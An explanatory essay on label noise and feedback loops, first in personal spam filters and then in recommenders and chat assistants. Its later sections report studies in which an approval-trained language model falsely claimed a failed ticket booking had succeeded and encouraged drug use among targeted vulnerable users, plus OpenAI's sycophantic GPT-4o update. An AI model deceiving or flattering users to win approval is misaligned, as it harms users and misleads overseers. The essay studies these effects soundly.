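Real users are more attentive than these models assume. They open the spam folder, and rescuing a single message gives the filter a correction it would otherwise never receive. If this happens often enough, a wrongful block should not last long.

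Raman and colleagues write that users often don't check the mail that a filter classifies as spam, which agrees with Cormack's description of ordinary use. Neither source gives a rate, so the calculations below show the effect of several possible rates.

Suppose the filter has blocked the library's mail and the quarantine keeps the last four weekly issues. When Ana looks in the folder, she has an even chance of noticing them. If she does, she rescues all the issues still there, and the filter lifts the block. It still applies the rule of five deletions, so it blocks the library again after about 30 more issues.

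| Ana's chance of looking in a given week | Average length of a block | Library issues lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2 weeks | 0.4% |
| 1 in 4 | 8 weeks | 12% |
| 1 in 26 | 52 weeks | 59% |
| Never | Permanent | 100% |

Looking every week repairs nearly all the damage, and looking about once a month repairs most of it. If Ana looks only twice a year, she still misses more than half of the library's issues. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a rescued issue counts as saved even if the event it announced has already taken place.

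A 50% chance of noticing is also optimistic if the folder is full. Ana would easily spot the library's message among ten but might miss it among 300. As Graham noticed, people have less reason to check the folder when the filter is good, so improving the filter can make wrongful blocks less common but also make them last longer.

Rescues are also unevenly spread across senders. When Ana asks a website for a login code and it doesn't arrive, she looks in the spam folder within a minute, because she knows the message should exist. If the filter puts a message from the school there about a trip nobody has mentioned to her, she has no reason to look. Most of her corrections will therefore be about mail she was already expecting.

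## Learning from mistaken labels and from the filter's own verdicts

When Ana rescues a message from quarantine, she gives her filter a label it would otherwise lack. But people misjudge messages, and they press buttons for reasons the designers didn't intend. They press nothing for most messages, and many filters then use their own uncorrected verdicts as labels. Users' mistakes and uncorrected filter errors both put wrong labels into the training data.

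### How often people mislabel mail

Cormack and Kołcz (2009) report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that people mislabel 3% to 7% of messages when researchers ask them to sort mail. Cormack and Kołcz suspect that labels from a "report spam" button are less accurate if the provider assumes that all unreported mail is good. One of the better filters of the time misclassified fewer than 0.5% of messages when it learned from accurate labels, so a user could easily be less reliable than the filter she was correcting.

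Much of the evidence comes from a website that Graham-Cumming set up to check the TREC 2005 public collection (*SpamOrHam*, 2006). Visitors saw random messages from the collection and voted on whether each was spam. The good mail, which filter researchers call "ham", came from Enron, an energy company whose messages became public during a criminal investigation. After about 207,000 votes, Graham-Cumming estimated that people were wrong about up to 2% of messages. Cormack and Kołcz later gave an error rate of 6.7% for the site's labels.

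Visitors were more likely to mislabel good mail than spam. Cormack and Kołcz compared one set of the visitors' labels, covering 80,476 messages, with labels that the TREC organisers had checked carefully. Their counts imply that visitors labelled 10.5% of the good messages as spam and 4.2% of the spam as good. Visitors repeatedly rejected legitimate e-cards and a US Airways marketing email, while many accepted a fraudulent message disguised as one from PayPal.

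These visitors were judging strangers' mail and could not know whether somebody at Enron wanted the airline's offers. Ana knows much more about her own mail, so her error rate may well be lower. Some of the apparent mistakes are differences of taste. According to *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007), gray mail makes it hard both to train a filter and to test one. In that study, the most reliable source for learning to recognise gray mail was mass mailings whose copies users had labelled differently. Even an imperfect detector improved an ordinary spam filter in preliminary experiments.

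Other wrong labels are deliberate. Graham-Cumming cites anecdotal evidence that people report legitimate mailing lists as spam to get off them. They have some reason to avoid the unsubscribe link, because spammers also include such links and send more spam to anyone who uses them. He warns that a shared filter that learns from mistaken reports might do worse than one that takes no feedback.

### Random errors and concentrated errors

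How much damage wrong labels do depends on which messages they fall on. Suppose a naive Bayes filter has learned from equal numbers of wanted and unwanted messages, and a random share e of all its labels is wrong. If a word really occurs in u unwanted and w wanted messages, the filter's counts for it will on average be

u′ = (1 − e)u + ew

w′ = (1 − e)w + eu

Subtracting the second from the first gives

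u′ − w′ = (1 − 2e)(u − w)

Random labeling errors shrink the difference between the counts, which weakens the evidence from a word. They don't reverse that evidence as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

Labeling errors concentrated in one kind of mail can reverse the filter's verdict. After learning from 2,000 labeled messages, Ana's filter gave the notice about free flu vaccinations a score of 0.20. If 100 of those labels are wrong at random, the notice scores about 0.25. But if only 40 are wrong, all on school notices that contain "pupils" and neither of the other two words in the calculation, the filter counts "pupils" as a sign of unwanted mail and the flu notice scores 0.91.

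| Wrong labels among 2,000 | Unwanted messages with "pupils" | Wanted messages with "pupils" | Score of the flu notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 100, at random | 7.25 | 47.75 | 0.25 |
| 40, all on school notices | 45 | 10 | 0.91 |

With Graham's threshold of 0.9, the notice would go to quarantine in the last case, although 98% of the labels are right.

Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, tested real filters with random labeling errors and with the natural errors of human users. They found that mistaken labels could harm or even break the best filters of the day, including recent winners at TREC. Their modifications protected the filters well against random errors, but natural errors remained difficult to handle. The difference would be explained if users' errors were concentrated in certain kinds of mail, and *Genre-based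 decomposition of email class noise* found that labeling errors in mail do depend substantially on content.

A year later, Cormack disputed his earlier finding. He and Kołcz concluded that filters probably cope about equally well with natural and random errors. They believed that errors in the labels used for scoring had distorted the earlier result for the best filter.

They also showed that a filter's settings affect how much harm wrong labels do. When a logistic regression filter learned from the SpamOrHam visitors' labels, it misclassified about 3.6% of messages. With a learning rate one tenth as large, it misclassified 1.3%, because each wrong label moved the weights less. The error rate of a support vector machine, another method that gives weights to features, fell from 5.4% to 0.85% after a change that made it fit individual labels less closely. However, a lower learning rate also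 makes the filter slower to follow a real change in what Ana wants.

The dispute is partly about what counts as an error. Cormack and Kołcz defined a message's true class as whatever most people would call it, taking the site's visitors as a sample of those people. Under that definition, most people can't be wrong about a message, so if most would call an airline's offers spam, the label "spam" is correct. That standard is reasonable for a filter that serves everybody, but it is less useful for Ana's filter, because her 40 school notices are mislabeled given what she wants, whatever other people would call them. So Cormack and Kołcz's result doesn't show that a personal filter can withstand errors that come from one person's habits.

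### When silence counts as agreement

Ana doesn't explicitly label most of her mail. Her filter could leave those messages out of its training, or it could use its own verdicts on them as labels, which is called self-training. Self-training gives the filter far more data, and if the filter is accurate, most of the labels will be right. But the wrong labels are the filter's own mistakes, so they fall on the kinds of mail it already missorts.

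A user's failure to correct a filter is weak evidence that the filter was right, in the inbox as well as in quarantine. Mojdeh (2012), in *Personal Email Spam Filtering with Minimal User Interaction*, argues that ordinary users are more likely to delete a spam message than report it, and that asking them to check the junk folder is "out of the question". A filter that treats silence as agreement would record the deleted spam as wanted and a school notice overlooked in the junk folder as unwanted.

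Suppose the filter blocks ten school notices and Ana doesn't object. It counts them as unwanted mail, so "pupils" and related words become more suspicious. In the next round of learning, it also blocks messages from the parents' association and the children's swimming club. A simple model shows when this process feeds itself. Let mₙ be the number of wanted messages misfiled in round n. Users correct a share c of them before the filter learns, and each uncorrected one leads to g misfiled messages in the next round. Then

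mₙ₊₁ = g(1 − c)mₙ

The error grows when g(1 − c) exceeds 1, or equivalently when c is below 1 − 1/g. If g is 1.5, users must correct more than a third of the misfiled messages for their number to fall. The table starts with ten misfiled messages.

| Round | Users correct 20% (c = 0.2) | Users correct 50% (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 2.4 |
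| 10 | 61.9 | 0.6 |

In the right-hand column, the errors over all rounds add up to 10/(1 − 0.75), or 40, which is four times the starting figure. In the left-hand column, growth would eventually stop because Ana gets a limited amount of mail that resembles the school's. The value of 1.5 for g is invented. In practice, g would depend on how closely the misfiled messages resemble other wanted mail and on how much correctly labeled mail the filter has to offset them. It could easily be below 1, in which case the errors would disappear without corrections.

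An average value of c can also be misleading. Suppose five of the ten misfiled messages are ones Ana is expecting, such as login codes, and she corrects 90% of them, while the other five are announcements she doesn't know about and she corrects 10%. The average is 50%, which is safe under the model. But the first group shrinks by a factor of 0.15 each round, and the second grows by a factor of 1.35. If neither group affects the other, the total falls from 10 to 7.5 in the first round, which makes the corrections appear to be working, but then rises to 9.2, 12.3 and, by the fifth round, 22.4.

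### Learning from another filter's verdicts

A filter can still improve a great deal with no labels from its user. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh (2009) trained new personal filters with no labels except the verdicts of general filters that served many people. They hoped that a personal filter that tolerates wrong labels would learn from the general filter's correct verdicts without learning most of its mistakes.

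Their first test used 123,100 messages from a 2008 spam-filtering competition. The general filter was a commercial program that Mojdeh's thesis identifies as Cloudmark. It checked whether a message was nearly identical to one somebody had already reported. The other tests used 266,424 messages that the Mr. X of the TREC experiments received between July 2008 and March 2009. One general filter for this mail was a large webmail service, which the thesis identifies as Gmail. The other was SpamAssassin, an open-source program that adds up points from blacklists, patterns in the text and other signs.

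The table shows the percentage of spam each filter missed. Within each column, the researchers set the filters to misfile the same share of good mail as the general filter did: 0.63% for Cloudmark, 4.24% for Gmail and 0.25% for SpamAssassin.

| Filter | Cloudmark test | Gmail test | SpamAssassin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General filter alone | 6.64% | 0.81% | 16.70% |
| Naive Bayes trained on its verdicts | 0.29% | 0.14% | 18.86% |
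| Logistic regression trained on its verdicts | 5.98% | 1.03% | 31.36% |
| Naive Bayes combined with the general filter | 0.25% | 0.11% | 9.13% |
| Logistic regression trained on user labels | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.65% |

In the Cloudmark test, naive Bayes cut missed spam from 6.64% to 0.29%, even though all its training labels came from the filter it outperformed. When used alone, none of the personal filters improved on SpamAssassin, but combining naive Bayes with SpamAssassin reduced missed spam by almost half.

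Cormack and Mojdeh attribute the difference to whether the general filter's mistakes look like noise to the personal filter. Cloudmark missed a spam message when nobody had yet reported a copy of it, or when it failed to recognize the copy. Neither reason has much to do with the words in the message. If Cloudmark caught 94 of 100 messages advertising the same drug, the drug's name would appear mainly in messages labeled as spam, and a naive Bayes filter trained on those labels would catch the other six. SpamAssassin relied heavily on patterns in the text, so a personal filter trained on the same text could learn those patterns along with their faults.

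The choice of personal filter mattered for a similar reason. Logistic regression is usually the stronger method when labels are accurate, but it can learn which features go with the general filter's mistakes, such as a blacklisted server's address in the message header, and then repeat those mistakes. Naive Bayes, a cruder method, did this less. But if a general filter regularly blocked the school's notices because they resembled advertising, even naive Bayes would learn to block them, since those mistakes would be closely tied to the words in the messages.

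The researchers never trained the general filters on the personal filters' verdicts, so a personal filter's mistakes did not affect the labels it received later, and the loop in the model above stayed open. The experiment shows that a filter can learn well from another filter's imperfect output, but it gives no estimate of g for a filter that learns from its own.

The table also doesn't show any reduction in lost mail, because the comparison held the share of misfiled good mail fixed. The researchers could equally have held missed spam fixed and measured the reduction in misfiled good mail. Gmail had put nearly 300 of Mr. X's 6,908 good messages in the spam folder. This surprised the researchers, so they checked one month by hand and confirmed that all of the roughly 30 misfiled messages were in the folder.

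User labels still gave by far the best results, and they took little effort. In the Cloudmark test, the filter could ask a simulated user about at most 1,000 messages, or 0.8% of the total. Mr. X himself labeled a folder of uncertain messages, which received 1.4% of his mail.

Mojdeh later reported that a study with users confirmed the benefit of learning from a commercial webmail filter. She had less success with semi-supervised learning, in which a filter learns from unlabeled messages as well as labeled ones. She adapted the best TREC filters to do this and tested them with delayed feedback and with training mail from other people. Only one adapted filter beat its ordinary version, and only when the training mail came from both different people and a different period.

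### Safeguards in SpamAssassin

SpamAssassin is still in use, and version 4.0.2 came out in August 2025. Its Bayesian learner adds points to a message's spam score or subtracts them, like any other rule. The *sa-learn* manual describes training the learner on its own verdicts. According to the manual, this is safe only if the user then retrains the learner on any errors she finds. SpamAssassin does not support the method because experiments strongly indicated that it does not work well.

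Instead, the program's automatic learning, which is on by default, takes its labels from the other rules. The documentation in Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Plugin::AutoLearnThreshold* sets out several restrictions:

- The score for automatic learning leaves out the learner's own points and any points from the user's personal settings.
- The program learns a message as good only if this score is below 0.1, and as spam only if it is at least 12.
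- A message learned as spam must normally have at least 3 points from its header, which holds the sender and other technical details, and 3 from its body.

Under the usual setting, a message needs only 5 points to count as spam. If the rules wrongly gave a school notice 6 points, SpamAssassin would treat it as spam but would not learn from it. Ana would miss that notice, but if she didn't correct the mistake, the filter would not become more likely to mark the next one as spam.

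The code in Apache SpamAssassin's *AutoLearnThreshold.pm* adds two further checks. SpamAssassin skips a message if the label contradicts the final verdict, which includes the learner's points, or if the learner favors the opposite label by more than one point. These checks protect an accurate learner from faulty rules, but they also let a mistaken learner block labels that would correct it, even though it cannot produce labels itself. Suppose the learner has come to treat the school's notices as spam and adds two points to each. Even if the other rules give a notice a score below 0.1, SpamAssassin will not learn it as good mail.

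Someone then has to correct the learner by hand. SpamAssassin makes this fairly easy, because it records whether it learned each message as spam or as legitimate mail. When a user submits a message with the opposite label, the program undoes the earlier training before it learns the new label. The manual recommends some training by hand in any case. It suggests that users move mail they have finished with to a folder for deleted messages and keep spam in a separate one, which also avoids treating a deletion as a report of spam.

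Cormack and Mojdeh criticized this caution, arguing that messages with extreme scores are the least useful for training a personal filter and that those with intermediate scores are usually the most informative. In their earlier tests, SpamAssassin's automatic learning had brought only a small improvement. They described it as learning only when the rules and the learner disagreed. In the current version this is an option, off by default, so the program normally keeps learning from messages that the learner already classifies with confidence. According to the documentation, the option usually works very well and prevents unnecessary "overlearning".

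### Mail and reports meant to mislead

Some wrong labels are caused by people who want the filter to fail. Anyone who knows Ana's address can send her a message, so a filter that trains on its own labels lets strangers add to its training data. Even correctly labeled spam can do harm. If it imitates the school's notices, the filter can become more likely to mark the real notices as spam because they use the same words.

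On a shared service, people can also submit false reports. Sculley and Cormack included "maliciously inaccurate" feedback among the kinds that filters have to withstand. In 2008, Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor proposed a system that tracks how reliably each user reports spam and relies on the reports of trustworthy users. They evaluated it on real complaints. Such a system makes false reports less effective, but it needs a way to tell dishonesty from unusual taste. If it measured reliability by agreement with other users, someone who sincerely wanted mail that most people rejected would lose influence over the filter.

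### Why measured accuracy can hide the damage

Wrong labels cause a second problem when the provider uses them to test the filter. Cormack and Kołcz give the example of a filter that misclassifies 0.5% of messages. If 6% of the test labels are wrong, the filter's measured error can be from 5.5% to 6.5%, depending on how often its mistakes coincide with those in the labels. A filter that misclassifies 1% of messages can have a measured error of 5% to 7%, so the worse filter may look better.

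The researchers' own best filter misclassified 6.8% of messages when measured against the visitors' labels, 1.8% against TREC's carefully checked labels, and 0.85% against labels the researchers made by combining the verdicts of many filters. On a measure of how well filters rank spam above good mail, it looked mediocre with the visitors' or TREC's labels but came first with the combined ones.

The distortion is worse when a filter has learned the mistakes in the test labels. Suppose Ana receives 500 messages a month, and her deletions wrongly label 30 school notices as unwanted. In January, her filter delivers all 30 notices and misfiles 10 other messages. By June, it has learned to block the notices and misfiles only 5 others. A provider that used her deletions as the correct answers would see errors fall from 40 to 5, when they had actually risen from 10 to 35.

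| Month | Errors according to what Ana wants | Errors according to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| January | 10 (2%) | 40 (8%) |
| June | 35 (7%) | 5 (1%) |

Combining several filters would not help if all of them had learned from Ana's deletions. Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge a milder form of this risk in their own method. All their filters judged messages by the text alone, so they might make the same mistakes.

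They also used a method that would expose Ana's problem. It compares two filters only on the messages they sort differently, and an independent judge decides which filter was right. The judge can make mistakes, as long as she is right more often than chance. A saved January copy of Ana's filter and the current one would sort 35 to 45 of the 500 June messages differently, including 30 from the school. Ana could look at those messages and say whether she wanted them.

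## When the system changes the person it learns from

Asking Ana to judge old messages reveals a filter's errors only if the filter has not influenced her answers. If she has lost interest in the theatre's newsletter because the filter removed it for months, she will truthfully say that she doesn't want the issues she missed. Induced preference change, in which a system alters what its user wants or does, can therefore make a filter look accurate.

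### Two ways to raise a score

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score better by learning more about its readers, or by changing its readership in ways that make clicks easier to predict. Readers' interests may shift, or readers who are hard to predict may leave. Both changes raise the score, though only the first is induced preference change. Krueger and colleagues don't regard every such effect as harmful. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes.

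An invented example shows why it matters how far ahead a system plans. Ana deletes about half of the theatre's issues, in no pattern, so a filter that earns a point for each correct prediction gets half a point a month. Suppose that withholding six issues would end her interest. The filter would earn nothing during those months, since she can't react to mail she doesn't see. Afterwards it could deliver every issue and correctly predict that she would delete it. Over H months, where H is at least 6, the two courses earn

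predicting her as she is: H/2

ending her interest first: H − 6

Ending Ana's interest in the theatre earns the filter more points than leaving it alone when H exceeds 12 months. A filter that plans six months ahead leaves her interest alone, because that earns 3 points and ending it earns none. One that plans two years ahead ends her interest, because that earns 18 points and leaving it alone earns 12. The filter was given only the aim of predicting deletions, but over two years it can do that better by changing her tastes.

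Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their simplest case, a person has two possible sets of wants, and a system can move her permanently from one to the other. She rates each step by the wants she has at the time. If the system can earn a higher average rating after the move than it ever could before, moving her is the best policy over a long enough period. Any ratings lost in making the move are lost only once, while the higher average continues, so the gain eventually outweighs the loss.

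This might seem to clear ordinary mail filters, which predict one message at a time and don't plan at all.

### How a short-sighted learner can act on long-term gains

Krueger and colleagues built a very small test for this. In each round, a learner can cooperate with its own future self or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round, so a learner that always cooperates averages half a point more per round than one that always defects. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its score in the current round, which is always higher if it defects. A simple learner almost always defected, as the researchers intended.

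They then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems. It runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, randomly changing settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Those that happened to be cooperating at the time of selection scored better, so the method copied them, though none had started to plan. Larger populations and more frequent selection both made cooperation more likely.

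In three of five runs, a different learner continued to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time without any outside selection. It kept a running estimate of each action's value and usually repeated its last action. It therefore tended to cooperate in consecutive rounds, and it credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had earned.

A mail provider may also select among versions of its filter. If engineers run twenty versions and each month keep those with the fewest recorded errors, a version that happens to make its users' habits more uniform could survive because uniform habits are easier to predict. This could happen even though each version is designed only to sort the next message correctly.

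The researchers also simulated a news feed. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something. Readers whose interests match the top article become more likely to return, and other readers become less likely to. Either way, that type of reader becomes more interested in the article's topic. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner. The readership and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

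The simulation can't show that real readers behave this way, because its designers built these changes into it. It does suggest that a routine tuning method can speed up the changes, but the extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, selection caused less change than ordinary training.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely restored the intended behaviour in the small test but did not work well in the news feed.

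### Simulated users whose tastes can move

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained to maximise engagement over a series of recommendations. The simulated users began with similar tastes. At each step they moved towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy, while still trying to enjoy what they currently liked. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes.

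The researchers scored the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their starting tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Tastes used for scoring | Short-sighted recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
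| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by the users' original tastes. It had shifted almost all users into the same narrow range of tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less strongly.

The last column shows a long-term recommender trained on all three scores, weighted equally. It did much better on the two lower rows, as expected given its training, but had about 30% less engagement.

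A company can't see its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from recorded choices. The model ranked the two long-term recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the scores of the harmful one, which had no penalty. Its estimate for the three scores combined was 8.91, and the actual total was 6.33. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planning system would manipulate tastes, and that real settings may differ.

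A shorter planning horizon is not always safer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts a click now but reduces the reader's trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses it every time, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning. A longer horizon can let a system account for the delayed harm of influencing people, but it also makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to benefit from them.

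### What is known about real recommendations

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) began their simulations with real records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Each simulated person took some items from a recommender's list and chose the rest alone. The researchers retrained the recommender on these choices at regular intervals.

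In comparisons of the final state of different runs, people who followed recommendations more often could appear to consume a wider variety of things. Within a single run, however, each person's variety shrank over time, with every recommender and in both datasets. A study that compares heavy and light users of recommendations at one moment could therefore find that the system broadens consumption even though everyone's consumption is narrowing.

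Some of the narrowing may have come from the simulated people themselves. When they chose alone, 40% of the items they considered were ones they had already chosen often, and another 40% were generally popular. The simulation also recorded only what people consumed, which can narrow without any change in what they want.

Experiments on real platforms have produced conflicting results. In their review, Barlacchi and colleagues cite studies in which recommendations widened what individuals explored and others in which they narrowed it. One large experiment found no short-term effect on political attitudes, while other work found that chains of recommendations led people to more extreme content. Such experiments are usually short, so they could miss a slow change, but real tastes may also be much harder to change than simulated ones. The case that recommenders change what people want, as well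 as what they consume, still depends heavily on models whose designers decided how tastes change.

### By which wants to judge the system

Suppose Ana's filter withholds all twelve of the theatre's issues in a year, and this causes her to lose interest after the sixth. The filter made twelve errors judged by what she wanted in January, six judged by what she wanted when each issue arrived, and none judged by what she wanted in December. If she would have lost interest after nine issues anyway, it made nine errors judged by what she would have wanted without the filter.

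The definition of preference drift uses Ana's wants at the time, so it can't be used to judge whether the filter should have changed them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for judging a system whose users change, and found a problem with each.

| Wants that count | Reason for choosing them | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
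| Those she has at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Those she had at the start | The system seems to have no reason to change her later wants | It holds her to old wants, and may still change her |
| Those she would have had without the system | People change anyway | The system can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her |
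| Those she has at each moment, provided the system leaves their development alone | This rules out influence completely | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| Those she has now, counting only the next step | The system ignores what it could gain from her future wants | Some influence pays at once, and the system becomes less useful |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Her wants might be free of known biases, for example | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it may still lead her away from it |
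| Every set she could come to have | The system acts only if none of them would prefer that it did not exist | Often only inaction qualifies |

In one example, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first conspiracy recommendation at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further one at +100. If the system goes by his preferences at each moment, converting him produces a net gain over three or more steps. If it goes by his final preferences, converting him produces a gain after one step. If it goes by his starting preferences, it won't convert him if he begins as a sceptic, but if he begins as a believer, it will try to keep him one, even if he later has doubts.

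Serving the wants a person starts with can also lead a system to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that serves this ambition talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him one, even though he rates every step at −10.

The ratings alone are not enough to judge whether an influence is objectionable. If Bob were a pupil who disliked mathematics until a tutor made it interesting, the same ratings could describe good teaching. Carroll and colleagues point out that people use educational assistants and therapy chatbots partly in order to change. Their last standard, which they propose themselves, allows influence that every version of the person would accept. Under this standard, Ana's filter could remove fraudulent messages but could not withhold the theatre's newsletter,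 because she would have objected to that in January.

The researchers assumed that the system knew all of a person's present and possible wants, so measuring these wants better would not remove the difficulty. Their model also cannot directly express what people would like to want. Ana might hope to grow fonder of the theatre, and that hope seems relevant to whether the filter should let her interest fade.

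### Assistants trained on approval

A "thumbs up" under a chatbot's answer is more explicit feedback than a deletion, but it records what the user thought of the answer at that moment, perhaps without knowing whether it was true. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training of chat assistants, in which people judge answers after reading them, to the standard of final wants. An assistant can do well on that standard by persuading the person judging it.

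In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model is trained to win such approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that other language models, playing the users, had marked as good or bad.

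In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so within a few rounds of training the assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged them. The assistant learned to encourage them and even to advise them on how to do it.

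Most people are unlikely to reward such answers, so the researchers then made only 2% of the users in this second setting do so. The background information suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour among the 2% while treating everyone else properly. It did so even when the background information did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

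Such behaviour is easy to miss in an average. Even if the assistant gave a harmful answer in nine out of ten conversations with the vulnerable users, those would be only 1.8% of all conversations. This model also scored the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxic language.

Two remedies worked only partly. Harmful behaviour remained common even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the second model to detect.

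Most of these results are closer to preference drift than to induced preference change. A traveller who approves of a false confirmation would reject it if she knew the facts, so the model has learned a preference she doesn't have. The assistant clearly changed users' behaviour in another setting, where they were undecided about something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. It learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. The simulation then gave them a good experience, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

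Long-term planning contributed little to these results, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers reply that repeating it with people would be costly and ethically difficult, and that a small minority of users giving misleading approval would be enough to produce the effect. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on real raters' approval had similar effects in less serious tasks.

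### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked, and gives each signal a weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In an early assessment, the company said that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

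A small invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

frank answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once w exceeds one third. When w is 20%, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer 0.66, but when w is 40%, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72. A moderate change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even though the main signal still rates the frank answer higher.

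The company released the update after its standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery specifically. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up data, the same kind of data the company had just added to the training. This made the trial poorly suited to showing that people were approving of the wrong things, just as Ana's deletions can't show that her filter has misinterpreted them.

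In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published that same week, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This could help if people come to resent flattery. But if flattery gradually makes them want more of it, maximising long-term satisfaction would encourage more flattery.

OpenAI's account shows that a large company released an overly agreeable model after users' approval had influenced both its training and the decision to release it. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the effect of the thumbs-up data can't be separated from the rest using this account. The account also doesn't show that users' wants changed in the few days before the model was withdrawn.

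Memory, which lets an assistant carry information about a user from one conversation to the next, could make the problem worse by showing the model what a particular person likes to hear. OpenAI reported that memory had added to the effects of flattery in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the trained model gave opposite advice to two users whose descriptions differed only in character, and stored memories could provide the same kind of description. The researchers expect stronger effects if a company trains part of the model separately for each user, but they did not test this.

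Still, a more personal answer isn't necessarily more agreeable. Gan and Dong found that one sentence about age or gender changed the content of a model's recommendations, but they didn't measure flattery. An assistant that remembers a request for blunt criticism should flatter that user less.

### People who steer the system

People who know that a system learns from their behaviour may also change that behaviour to influence it. In 2002 the Wall Street Journal described owners of TiVo, a television recorder that predicted their tastes and recorded extra programmes for them. One man's machine kept recording programmes with gay themes, so he tried to correct it by recording war films. It then began to record documentaries about prominent Nazis. He had chosen the films to change what the machine recorded, but it treated them as evidence of what he liked to watch.

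Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, cite surveys finding that people adapt what they consume to the recommendation algorithm. They model people who want to limit the algorithm's influence on their opinions. In the model, an opinion is a number between −1 and 1. When someone clicks on a recommended item, her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, the current opinions of the people around her and the opinion in the item. If she doesn't click, the average includes only the first two.

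Suppose a person's original opinion is 0, she has no social contacts, and she always receives items with an opinion of 1. Her own current opinion takes the place of her contacts' opinions. The weights are 0.5 for her original opinion, 0.3 for her current one and 0.2 for the item. If she clicks every time, her opinion moves to 0.2, then 0.26, and eventually settles near 0.29. Now suppose she halves her chance of clicking whenever her opinion is at least 0.1 from where it began. The first click moves her opinion to 0.2, so the chance falls from 1 to 1/2, and every later click halves it again. Eventually she almost never clicks, and her opinion returns to 0.

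Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show that, in a model, a user who cares enough about keeping her views can benefit from clicking less on items she enjoys, because this protects her opinion from their influence. A platform that counted her clicks would probably treat this as a loss of interest in the subject. Clicking less protects her less well if she has friends, because they may keep clicking and pass the influence on to her. The users in these results are simulated or mathematical, so the results don't show how many real people behave this way.

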